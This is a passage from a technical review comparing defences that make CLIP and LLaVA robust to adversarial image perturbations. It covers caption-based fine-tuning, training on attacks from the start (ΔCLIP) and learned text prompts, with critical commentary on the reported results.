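| FARE's term plus class names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| FARE's term plus captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

Adding class names to FARE improves robust accuracy on unseen datasets by less than a point, and replacing the names with captions adds another 2.5 points. On ImageNet itself, class names do better than captions by seven points, as one would expect if they tie the model to its training classes. The comparison is imperfect because the class-name version compares each image with all 1,000 names, while the caption version compares it only with the captions in its batch. But both versions trained on the same images for the same time, so extra data or training cannot explain the gap.

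Captions also helped on some of the image types where class names do badly. Robust accuracy rose from 9.4% to 14.6% on textures and from 11.7% to 14.2% on scenes, but barely changed on satellite images.

With a larger version of CLIP, QT-AFT's robust accuracy averaged 24.7% over 12 datasets, slightly below FARE's 25.5%. The deficit comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two classes. FARE scores exactly 48.0% there on both clean and attacked images, the score a model would get by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%, but this lead is small compared with its lead on the smaller model.

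The other result is that the QT-AFT encoder did about as well as FARE's under attack when the researchers put it into two larger systems, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. LLaVA's captions for attacked images scored slightly lower with QT-AFT's encoder than with FARE's. Caption training seems most likely to help a system that writes descriptions, so this counts against the broader claim that captions teach a more general robustness.

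Writing the captions with InternVL took about ten days on two GPUs, while fine-tuning the smaller CLIP took only ten hours on one. A smaller captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, finished in three days on one GPU, and the encoder trained on its captions was nearly as robust, at 25.5%.

### Which words matter

To find out which parts of a caption improve robustness, the researchers removed different kinds of words and retrained the model. Training with full captions gave 25.8% robust accuracy on the unseen datasets.

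Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered this figure to 24.3%. The proposed explanation is that words for colour, shape and size apply to many classes, so learning to recognise those properties under attack should help with classes the model has never seen. Removing function words such as "on", "under" and "the" lowered it to 24.9%, and shuffling the word order lowered it to 24.0%. Captions without any nouns still gave 23.2%, almost the same as class names, so words that name no object can evidently guide the training about as well as the object's name.

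A version that kept only the nouns, with no adjectives, adverbs, function words or sentence structure, still scored 25.6%. If words for properties were worth 1.5 points on their own, this version should have lost at least that much. Each version has only one reported figure, so differences of about a point may partly reflect chance in training.

The results on the texture dataset, whose class names are adjectives, are just as hard to interpret. Removing all nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%, which suggests that adjectives teach textures, but captions with only nouns scored the same 14.6% as the full captions. The ablation is fairly good evidence that listing the things in a picture works better than giving one name. It is less certain that describing their properties helps further.

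Caption length may matter for the same reason. A smaller version of InternVL wrote shorter captions and made more mistakes. For example, it described a bear on a rocky outcrop where the larger model identified a marmot. Training on the smaller model's captions gave 24.7%. The two sets of captions matched the images about equally well by CLIP's similarity scores, so the researchers attribute the difference to the amount of detail.

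### Several descriptions for each class

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use descriptions of each class, which take far less writing than a caption for each image. They argue that the sentence "a photo of a platypus" is a poor measure of whether an image shows a platypus, and that a description mentioning a beaver-like body and a duck's bill is a better one.

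Zhang and colleagues attacked images from six animal classes by lowering their similarity to the usual template, and every image became less similar to it. When they measured similarity to descriptions written by a language model, only 64.8% had become less similar to the right class. With a third measure, which also cuts the image into parts and matches each part to the descriptions, the figure was 28.6%. They conclude that attacks found with a template are often too weak to be useful in training.

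This overstates the case somewhat. An attacked image of a dog can stay just as similar to the "dog" descriptions and still end up closer to the "cat" ones, which is enough to fool CLIP. Cutting up the image may also disrupt a perturbation computed for the whole image, regardless of the text used for comparison.

Their method, SAFT, uses M descriptions of the right class y:

L = −(1/M) · Σₘ cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y,ₘ))

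To raise this loss, the attack has to move the image away from the descriptions on average. Training brings the image back towards them. In one version, SAFT-L, a language model describes what the class looks like. In the other, SAFT-M, GPT-4o-mini also receives five training images of the class and describes what sets it apart from other objects.

Language models sometimes invent things, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog described as a winged mythical creature. To filter out such descriptions, they use CLIP's text encoder to compare each description with the bare class name, and keep the five most similar. This checks relevance rather than truth, so a sentence about a dog with six legs would probably pass. Filtering still raised SAFT-L's average robust accuracy on 15 unseen datasets from 33.6% to 35.4%, and slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

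The experiments build on TGA-ZSR's loss, so TGA-ZSR with its single template is the right comparison. After training on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, TGA-ZSR scored 31.5% under PGD with 100 steps, almost four points less than SAFT-L. SAFT-L also kept its lead when Zhang and colleagues reworded the test prompt in 12 ways, for example as "a sketch of a" or "a plastic" followed by the class name. However, SAFT-L used nearly twice as much memory as TGA-ZSR and took about 40% longer to train.

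It is doubtful how much of the lead comes from richer text. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank to 1.2 points (30.1% against 28.9%). When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead, PMG-AFT, which uses only class names, scored 32.8% under PGD, ahead of SAFT-M (31.7%), SAFT-L (30.8%) and TGA-ZSR (29.0%). Both versions of SAFT had much higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT (over 63% against 55%), but only slightly higher than TGA-ZSR (62.4%).

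The number of descriptions has an even stranger effect. Averaged over four datasets, SAFT-L's robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description per class, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on the same datasets, and SAFT-L scores below that with three, four, seven, nine or ten descriptions. If variety in the text produced the gain, accuracy should rise or level off as descriptions are added, but it rises and falls. Zhang and colleagues chose five, the best setting, using datasets that are also part of their main comparison.

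They report a much larger lead over FARE, ten points, on a bigger version of CLIP. But for three of the datasets in that comparison, SAFT-L's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places. This is almost certainly an error, and it inflates the average.

### Fine-tuning on web captions

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial fine-tuning should use the same loss and the same kind of data as CLIP's original training, which used web captions. Training on class names pulls every photograph of a dog towards a single text embedding, whatever else the photographs show, whereas web data gives each image its own text.

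In a small experiment, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 100,000 clean images. With labelled ImageNet images, average accuracy on 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%, but with image-text pairs from the web it was almost unchanged at 62.1%. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial fine-tuning may therefore be due to the training data rather than the attacks.

AdvFLYP trains on one million image-caption pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web data, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. It uses CLIP's pretraining loss on batches of 256 pairs. This loss compares each text with all the images in the batch, so each image's perturbation affects the loss of the others, and PGD has to adjust all 256 perturbations together. As in TeCoA, the text encoder stays frozen. Training it as well lowered robust accuracy by almost four points.

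Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results because each image was compared with too few wrong texts. Larger batches improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, possibly because PGD finds weaker attacks when it adjusts more images at once.

Web captions are noisy, and an attack based on a bad caption can push an image's embedding far from where it started. The full version of AdvFLYP limits this with two extra loss terms. The first is PMG-AFT's comparison of probabilities, and the second keeps the attacked image's embedding close to both the clean image's embedding and the one the original CLIP gives the attacked image. The first term mainly improved robustness, and the second mainly improved clean accuracy.

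Against AutoAttack at 1/255, the basic version averaged 34.9% on the 14 datasets and the full version 37.7%. PMG-AFT scored 33.9% and TeCoA 32.2%, both after training on ImageNet. The full version's clean accuracy was 55.8%, better than PMG-AFT's 54.3%. (TGA-ZSR, on which SAFT builds, fell from 37.9% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. That is far worse than its AutoAttack results elsewhere, and a reason to treat SAFT's PGD figures with caution.)

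### Training on attacks from the start

AdvFLYP briefly trains CLIP on its pretraining data again. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead redid the pretraining. (This is a different group from the Wang, Zhang and colleagues who developed PMG-AFT.) They suspected that fine-tuning on a dataset as small as ImageNet would always overfit, so they trained a new model, ΔCLIP, from scratch to match attacked images with their captions.

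The images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. Half the captions were the originals and half were descriptions written by a model. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it. They also added a loss for generating captions, which had improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early trials.

Most of ΔCLIP's training used small images and short attacks to limit computation. Training began with 5.12 billion images of 112 by 112 pixels and two PGD steps each, continued with 512 million at 224 by 224 and three steps, and ended with 128 million at 336 by 336 and four steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. This took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. In all, ΔCLIP processed more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE does in its two passes over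 ImageNet.

ΔCLIP's gains are far larger than those from better text during fine-tuning. At 4/255, it classified 60.0% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, against 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE, although it never trained on ImageNet's labels. On a dataset of car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE 12.7%; on textures, they scored 45.4% and 17.3%. ΔCLIP's accuracy on clean images was mostly close to that of ordinary CLIP models, and higher on the car dataset, at 91.7%.

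The second half of the defence concerns LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. Its developers trained it on images paired with questions or instructions and the right answers, a step called instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues built three versions with ΔCLIP as the encoder. ΔLLaVA had ordinary instruction tuning. For the two versions of Δ²LLaVA, they attacked every image during instruction tuning to make the model predict the wrong next word, and trained it to predict the right one. One version used an attack budget of 4/255 and the other 8/255.

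The table gives a score for agreement with human-written captions on the COCO dataset and accuracy on questions from the VQAv2 dataset.

| Model | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Questions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, FARE encoder | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
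| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the new encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds a little at 4/255 and more at 8/255, but the 8/255 version reduces clean performance about as much as FARE does on these tasks. The tuning helps most against an attacker who wants the model to output a particular sentence, such as a warning to sell one's stocks. With a budget of 16/255, that attack succeeded in 55% of attempts on ΔLLaVA and 3.3% on Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. Instruction tuning could not replace the robust encoder, because the model collapsed when Wang and colleagues tried it with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

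The second stage is also fairly cheap. Training the 8/255 version took a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

### Better text or more data

The four methods change the text, but AdvFLYP and ΔCLIP change the images too, and ΔCLIP changes nearly everything. The best attempt to separate text from images is an experiment by Xing and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote a caption for every ImageNet image. They trained on these pairs with the full AdvFLYP loss and tested with AutoAttack at 1/255:

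| Training data | Robust, 14 datasets | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class names (PMG-AFT) | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet with generated captions | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| One million web pairs | 37.7% | 29.5% |

The first two rows use the same images, so the three-point gain must come from the captions or the loss. The loss probably contributes little. When Xing and colleagues used the pretraining loss with class names, robust accuracy fell slightly, and adding the embedding term to PMG-AFT changed nothing. The captions therefore probably account for most of the three points, close to the 2.5 points that QT-AFT gained from the same change. Two groups thus found a similar, modest benefit with different captioning models and budgets.

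Switching from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added only 0.8 points on average, but the effect varied widely by kind of image. Captions on ImageNet images helped most on small pictures of everyday objects, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy on scenes stayed at about 29% with captions and rose to 34.4% with web pairs. On car models, web pairs added five points to the gain from captions. For kinds of images that are rare in ImageNet, better descriptions of the ImageNet images seem to be a poor substitute for training on other images.

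The amount of data has a bigger effect than the change from class names to captions. With 100,000 web pairs, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 31.8%, below PMG-AFT's on ImageNet. Using a million pairs raised it by six points, about twice the gain from switching to captions, and accuracy was still rising at that size.

Generated captions are also, in a sense, more data. The captioning models learned to recognise ducks, birch trees and marmots from enormous collections of images, and CLIP gains some of that knowledge through the captions. Training on ImageNet with such captions therefore uses information from outside ImageNet. This weakens the claim that language itself provides the robustness, though it doesn't make the captions less useful.

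ΔCLIP's results don't show whether full captions teach more robustness than class names, because ΔCLIP differs in other ways from the versions of TeCoA and FARE that Wang and colleagues compared it with. It is a larger model, takes larger images, and trained for much longer on different data. They did not train a version without the generated captions, or a smaller one on the same data. The experiments with AdvFLYP make it likely that scale accounts for most of the difference in robustness, since no change of text during fine-tuning has gained more than a few points. ΔCLIP still did worse than FARE on satellite images, where its robust accuracy was 5.0% and FARE's was 11.1%.

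## The view that a learned text prompt can defend a frozen model

The defences described so far retrain the image encoder, and the largest gains came from the training that used the most compute. Supporters of learned prompts prefer to leave the model unchanged. An attack succeeds when it brings an image's embedding closer to a wrong text than to the right one, and a defender can also correct this by moving the text embeddings.

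In the dog example, the attacked photograph has a similarity of 0.23 to the "dog" sentence and 0.26 to the "cat" sentence. If different wording around the class names changed these figures to 0.27 and 0.25, CLIP would answer correctly, even though the perturbation would still be in the image and the image's embedding would be the same. A prompt that had this effect on most attacked images would defend the model, at least until attackers computed new perturbations against it.

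Li and colleagues (not the group behind LAAT) first checked whether a prompt's wording affects robustness. They tested one model with six prompts, using attacks computed with each of the six. Under the strongest attack, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets was 10.6% for "this is a photo of a [class]", 10.0% for the bare class name and 8.5% for four strings of random letters followed by the class name. The range is only about two points, but none of the prompts had been chosen for robustness.

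Prompts are also practical because they are tiny compared with the model, and CLIP already takes text as input, so nothing in the model has to change. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning takes too many resources for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, and that it can distort what a model learned in pretraining. With learned prompts, a developer could keep one copy of the model and switch prompts between tasks.

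### Attacking the images only once

The cheapest version is AdvPT, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, built on CLIP's standard encoder. (They are not the Zhang, Huang and colleagues who developed SAFT.) Training works as follows:

1. Attack every training image once, using ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. The attack uses no text and simply pushes the image's embedding away from that of the clean image.
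2. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and store their embeddings.
3. Discard the image encoder for the rest of training.
4. Put 32 trainable vectors in front of each class name, run the results through the frozen text encoder, and compare them with a batch of stored embeddings.
5. Adjust the 32 vectors to lower the loss, then repeat steps 4 and 5 with the next batch.

The loss is cross-entropy:

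L = −log [ exp(cos(e′, g(V, c_y)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(e′, g(V, cₖ)) / τ) ]

Here e′ is the stored embedding of an attacked image, V stands for the 32 vectors, and cₖ is the name of class k. This is TeCoA's loss, except that the image embeddings stay fixed and the text changes.

AdvPT needs to attack each image only once. The image encoder never changes and the attack ignores the prompt, so attacking the same image again later would produce much the same result. On most datasets, AdvPT trains for 100 passes over the data. Adversarial training of the same length with ten PGD steps would run each image through the encoder about 1,100 times, compared with 11 for AdvPT.

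Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on Oxford Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, including the time needed to create the stored embeddings. They report that AdvPT took at most a tenth as long. They also claim an overall advantage of more than 100 times, seemingly by multiplying this speedup by a tenfold advantage in the improvement achieved. The speedup is plausible, but it should be smaller for datasets with many classes, since each update sends one prompt per class through the text encoder.

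They tested AdvPT with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, twice the training budget. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP:

| Dataset | Clean, hand-written prompt | Clean, AdvPT | Attacked, hand-written prompt | Attacked, AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 71.4% | 87.6% | 6.4% | 37.4% |
| Textures (DTD) | 44.4% | 67.9% | 11.1% | 39.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 47.8% | 68.1% | 22.2% | 55.4% |
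| Food | 86.1% | 84.4% | 14.0% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet | 66.1% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |

Accuracy on clean images rose on seven of the eight datasets, so this defence seems to avoid the usual loss. This is partly because AdvPT trains on labelled images from each dataset, which the hand-written prompts don't use. To see whether the extra data also explained the robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained a plain classification layer on clean images from the same datasets. It had high clean accuracy but scored only 4% to 14% under attack. Prompts trained on clean images were also much less robust than AdvPT's, though slightly more accurate on clean images.

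The attack in this test was mild. It pushed an image's embedding away from its starting point without using the text or aiming at any wrong class, and an undefended model still got some images right at a budget where CLIP normally gets almost none. On the largest CLIP model, hand-written prompts scored between 20% and 50% under this attack but 0.0% on all eight datasets under AutoAttack, which uses the text. AdvPT scored between 3% and 30% under AutoAttack, but even in that test, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the learned prompt.

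Zhang and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a different network, to simulate an attacker who doesn't have CLIP's weights. AdvPT raised accuracy from 60.7% to 79.0% on flowers, but only from 28.6% to 30.2% on ImageNet and from 68.3% to 68.7% on food. Clean accuracy on flowers rose by almost as much, so the gain there is hard to attribute to robustness.

AdvPT changes only the text, so it works well alongside methods that clean up the input image. Under the PGD attack, randomly rescaling each flower image gave 60.1% accuracy with hand-written prompts and 87.5% with AdvPT, almost the same as on clean images.

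### Attacking the current prompt

Li and colleagues' method, adversarial prompt tuning (APT), repeats the attack throughout training. It has to start from a robust encoder, and they used one fine-tuned with TeCoA.

The input to the text encoder for class j is

tⱼ = [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_M [class j]

where each [V] is a trainable vector and M is usually 16. Li and colleagues tested both shared vectors and class-specific ones, which on ImageNet's 1,000 classes bring the prompt to 8.2 million numbers. Placing the class name at the front, in the middle or at the end made almost no difference.

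One round of training has four steps:

1. Put the current vectors in front of every class name and compute the text embeddings.
2. Attack a batch of 32 images with three PGD steps, raising the loss against those text embeddings.
3. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Work backwards through the text encoder and adjust the vectors to lower the loss.

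The main design choice is which text to use for the attack in step 2. Li and colleagues compared three options. The "constant" attack always uses "a photo of a [class]", so the perturbed images can be stored and reused. The "on-the-fly" attack uses that round's prompt. The "perturbed" attack also uses that round's prompt, but first shifts its vectors slightly in the direction that raises the loss, to try to find harder training examples.

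The table shows averages over 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class and a budget of 4/255. Hand-written prompts scored 33.0% on clean images and 10.3% under attack.

| Training attack | Shared, clean | Shared, robust | Class-specific, clean | Class-specific, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 44.4% | 12.3% | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| On-the-fly | 51.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% | 20.7% |
| Perturbed, small nudges | 51.6% | 20.3% | 54.2% | 20.7% |
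| Perturbed, large nudges | 53.3% | 18.0% | 55.1% | 19.4% |

The constant attack taught the prompt a good deal about the datasets but little about resisting attacks. Its robust accuracy was only one or two points above that of hand-written prompts. Attacking the current prompt added eight or nine points. Nudging the prompt as well gained nothing in robustness, and large nudges reduced it, probably because the prompt then trained against attacks on text that differed too much from its own. Li and colleagues chose the on-the-fly attack, which is also cheaper because the perturbed attack needs extra runs through the text encoder. (*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to make the training attacks more varied in another way, by combining and mutating the perturbed images that PGD finds.)

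These results cast doubt on AdvPT, which also attacks each image once and never updates the attack. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* by running AdvPT and APT on the same robust encoder at 4/255. With all the training data, AdvPT was more accurate than APT on clean images (58.8% against 54.9%) but much less accurate under PGD (15.3% against 23.7%).

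AdvPT may add almost nothing in this setting. Li and colleagues also compared their shared prompts with prompts trained on clean images, again with 16 images per class. Averaged over the 11 datasets, training on attacked images raised robust accuracy by about 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Clean-trained prompts must therefore have scored about 13% under attack, and AdvPT scored 13.1% in Zhao and colleagues' tests with the same amount of data. By the same comparison, about three points of APT's ten-point gain over hand-written prompts came from fitting the prompt to each dataset, and about seven came from training on attacked images.

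APT takes less compute than fine-tuning mainly because it uses fewer images. Each update saves little, since it still needs three runs through the image encoder and back for the attack, plus one more run for the loss. Training on 16 images of each of 102 flower species for 200 passes takes about 1.3 million runs through the image encoder, compared with about 38 million for TeCoA's original recipe on ImageNet. But APT depends on that fine-tuning having already been done.

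### Learned prompts against learned pixels and a linear layer

Li and colleagues compared APT with two other ways of adapting a frozen robust encoder. Adversarial visual prompting keeps the hand-written text and trains a border of pixel values φ around every image to minimize the loss on clean and attacked images together:

min over φ of L(x + φ) + L(x + δ + φ)

The training attack δ ignores the border, much as the constant attack ignores the learned prompt.

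Partial adversarial fine-tuning discards the text encoder and uses attacked images to train only a new linear layer on top of the image encoder. This comparison matters most for the argument about text because the linear layer doesn't use text.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255, both averaged over the 11 datasets. "All" means the full training set, except on ImageNet, where it means 100 images per class. Hand-written prompts need no training, so their scores stay at 33.0 / 10.3 throughout.

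| Training images per class | Visual prompting | Linear layer | APT, shared | APT, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

With all the training data, class-specific prompts raise clean accuracy by 26.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.7 points over hand-written prompts. The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to a prompt with one learned vector, which gained about 13 points on clean images and 8.5 under attack. In a separate test with 16 images per class, one shared vector gave 16.8% robust accuracy and sixteen gave 20.2%, so one vector provided roughly two-thirds of the improvement that sixteen did. When each class had its own vectors, using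 more than one per class made no difference to robustness.

APT's gains vary widely between datasets. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of shared prompts trained on all the data, APT raised robust accuracy on flowers from 8.7% to 44.9%, but on ImageNet only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The encoder had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet with hand-written prompts, so a new prompt could add little. On flowers, the model classified only 30.4% of clean images correctly with the hand-written prompt, compared with 80.9% with APT. Much of the gain in robust accuracy on such datasets comes from images that the model had previously misclassified even without an attack.

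Visual prompting barely helps, however much data is used. Adding it to an already trained shared APT prompt raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Visual prompting has also done badly without a robust encoder. Li and colleagues cite an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment in which a visual prompt raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 16.7% but cut its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%.

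The linear layer is a much stronger competitor. With one image per class, it does worse than no training, because it starts with no information about the classes, while a prompt starts from their names. But with 16 images per class it has the best robust accuracy in the table, and it is still slightly ahead with all the data. At the smaller budget of 1/255, it leads with 16 images per class (51.0% against 49.1%) and falls just behind class-specific prompts with all the data (56.9% against 57.1%).

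Class-specific prompts are still more accurate on clean images, and Li and colleagues reasonably describe this as a better balance between accuracy and robustness. But under attack, the linear layer still correctly classifies about 50% of the images it got right before the attack, compared with 45% for class-specific prompts. Prompts have no size advantage here either, because a linear layer on 512-number embeddings has about as many weights as a class-specific prompt with one vector per class. The linear layer can also be used without a text encoder. Text seems to help mainly when labelled images are scarce.

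There are exceptions. On ImageNet, the linear layer trained with 16 images per class had a clean accuracy of 31.9%, compared with 39.9% for hand-written prompts, and longer training with 100 images per class did not solve the problem. The linear layer and class-specific prompts both did poorly on sketches of ImageNet's classes, where class-specific prompts scored 4.8% under attack and shared prompts scored 8.0%. Class-specific prompts also did worse than hand-written prompts on ImageNet itself.

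### More prompts instead of longer ones

Lengthening a shared prompt has diminishing returns. Zhao and colleagues compared single long prompts with sets of shorter ones that had the same total number of vectors. On five datasets, two prompts of 16 vectors each gave 3.9 points more robust accuracy than one prompt of 32, and four prompts of 16 gave 4.3 points more than one of 64. They think that long prompts are harder to train and that one prompt cannot fit every kind of attacked image.

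Adversarial mixture prompt tuning (AMPT) usually trains eight prompts. A small network uses the image's embedding to give each prompt a weight, and the image is compared with the weighted average of each class's eight text embeddings. Two images of dogs can therefore be compared with slightly different "dog" embeddings.

On Caltech101, with 16 images per class, APT scored 56.8% under attack. Averaging several prompts equally gave 59.2%, and weighting them with the small network gave 60.1%. The gain was smaller across all 11 datasets, where AMPT scored 20.9% and APT scored 20.3%. Zhao and colleagues report a larger gain of 2.2 points when training on all the data, but this depends on a strange result for APT on satellite images, where it scored higher under AutoAttack (29.8%) than under PGD (24.5%), even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. Li and colleagues' own average for APT in this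 setting was 24.8%, which would reduce AMPT's gain to about one point.

### What happens with other classes

Shared prompts can be used with any class name, so Li and colleagues trained one on ImageNet and tested it on the other ten datasets. The prompt was a single vector, trained on 100 images per class. It raised the TeCoA encoder's average robust accuracy from 10.4% to 12.1% and its average clean accuracy from 31.4% to 32.5%. Visual prompting reached 11.2% robust and 31.4% clean accuracy.

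This gain is small, and much of it comes from the pets dataset, where robust accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The average gain on the other nine datasets was about 1.1 points. Most of the gain in clean accuracy also disappears when the baseline is hand-written prompts adapted to each dataset, which scored 32.3%.

ImageNet's many classes may also make it an unusually good training set for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues trained APT on Caltech101, which has about 100 classes, and tested it on nine other datasets. Its accuracy averaged 3.4% under attack and 14.8% on clean images. Their figures for hand-written prompts on the same datasets average 6.7% and 27.4%, so the learned prompt made the model worse, on average, outside the dataset it was trained on.

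In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they trained prompts on some classes of a dataset and tested them on the rest. APT raised robust accuracy on the training classes from 14.6% with hand-written prompts to 27.4%. On the new classes, it lowered robust accuracy from 16.1% to 11.0% and clean accuracy from 42.2% to 30.1%. As training continued, the loss on attacked images of new classes rose, while the loss for the training classes stayed stable or fell.

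They blame shortcuts, meaning patterns that separate the training classes under attack but have no bearing on other classes. Their method, ADAPT, trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up these shortcuts. The decoys learn from the same attacked images, with a penalty for staying close to the hand-written prompts. The prompt that developers actually use has the loss

L = L_CE + β · ‖t − t_hand‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, t̄_decoy)

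L_CE is APT's cross-entropy loss. The next term keeps the text embeddings t close to those of the hand-written prompts. The last term keeps t̄, the average of t over all classes, at right angles to the decoy's average.

ADAPT raised robust accuracy on new classes to 15.7% and clean accuracy to 39.0%, without losing accuracy on the training classes. Robust accuracy fell to 12.5% without the term for hand-written prompts and to 13.2% without the term for decoys. Both parts therefore help, but what they achieve is mostly a repair. On new classes, ADAPT is still slightly behind the hand-written prompts that APT set out to improve. (FAP, which learns prompts for both encoders, also did much better than APT on these classes.)

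### What the learned vectors mean

Ordinary words occupy only some points in the space of possible vectors, and training can produce a vector anywhere between them. People usually interpret such a vector by finding the word whose vector is closest.

The words closest to the learned vectors make little sense. For prompts with one learned vector, the closest word was "wannabe" for flowers, "instyle" for pets and "strategic" for aircraft. The closest words to the 16 vectors for ImageNet included "daisies", "hashtags" and "artillery". AdvPT's vectors are no clearer, and one of its vectors for food is closest to "pancreatic".

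Li and colleagues suggest that APT may have learned something beyond human vocabulary that helps against perturbations humans cannot see. Another explanation they give is that a vector's nearest word may still be too far away to describe it. Some vectors were more than twice as far from their nearest word as others, and there is no agreed distance at which a word stops being a fair description. One vector for textures was nearest to "popefrancis", but that distance was the largest in their list.

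An experiment by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, supports this second explanation. They replaced APT's vectors with the closest words and tested the resulting text. With 16 training images per class at 4/255, it scored 34.3% on clean images and 11.2% under attack, barely better than hand-written prompts. The original vectors had scored 51.1% and 20.2% in Li and colleagues' tests, so converting them to words loses most of whatever makes them work.

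### Searching for real words

Zhou and colleagues wanted a prompt that anyone could type, because learned vectors have to go directly into the text encoder's embedding layer and many users only have access to the text box. Their method, parameter-free prompt tuning (PFPT), adds 16 tokens from CLIP's vocabulary to the usual sentence, for example after "a photo of a cat".

The vocabulary has 49,408 entries, including whole words and fragments, so trying every combination of 16 is impossible. PFPT narrows the search in two stages:

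1. For each of the 16 positions, calculate which vocabulary entries should most increase the probability of the right class on attacked images. Keep a ranked list of the best candidates.
2. Join the top candidates from all the positions into one string, the second-ranked candidates into another, and so on. Test each string and keep the best.

The score in the second stage is

score = KL(with ‖ without) + λ · (1 − accuracy on attacked images)

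and lower is better. The first term compares the model's predictions on clean images with and without the added words, so that the words don't disturb CLIP's normal behaviour too much. The second favours words that help under attack.

This tests very few of the possible combinations. With three positions and two candidates for each, PFPT would test two of the eight possible strings. It could easily miss words that work well together but have different ranks.

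At 4/255, with 16 training images per class, PFPT averaged 37.6% accuracy on clean images and 13.8% under attack. Zhou and colleagues present this as a clear improvement over APT, but they compared PFPT with a version of APT whose vectors had been converted to words. PFPT's gain in robust accuracy was a little over a third of the gain from APT's original vectors, and it fell further behind with more data.

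Real words did better than vectors when data was scarcest. With one image per class, PFPT scored 36.4% and 12.6%, while shared APT vectors scored 33.1% and 11.4%. Limiting the choice to existing words probably makes it harder to overfit to a few images. On ImageNet, PFPT reached 14.8% robust accuracy with 16 images per class, while a shared APT prompt of four vectors had reached 12.3%. This is surprising because real words are points in the space that APT searches. APT's training may be missing better solutions, although PFPT's prompt was also longer.

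The words that PFPT learned on ImageNet carried over to the ten other datasets about as well as APT's vector did. They gave 12.0% robust accuracy, compared with 10.3% for hand-written prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the words don't form a coherent sentence and that each dataset needs its own set. People can read and type the words but can't tell from them why the prompt works.

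## The view that prompts are needed in both the image and the text encoder

A learned text prompt can change the class embeddings, but not the embedding of an attacked image. In CLIP's standard encoder, a perturbation too small to see can move that image embedding a long way. If attacks can push photographs of dogs and cats into the same part of the embedding space, no placement of the text embeddings for "dog" and "cat" will separate them. On this view, the defence also has to change how the image encoder processes images. Its supporters add trainable vectors to both encoders, keep CLIP's own weights frozen, and train both sets of vectors together on a few images per class.

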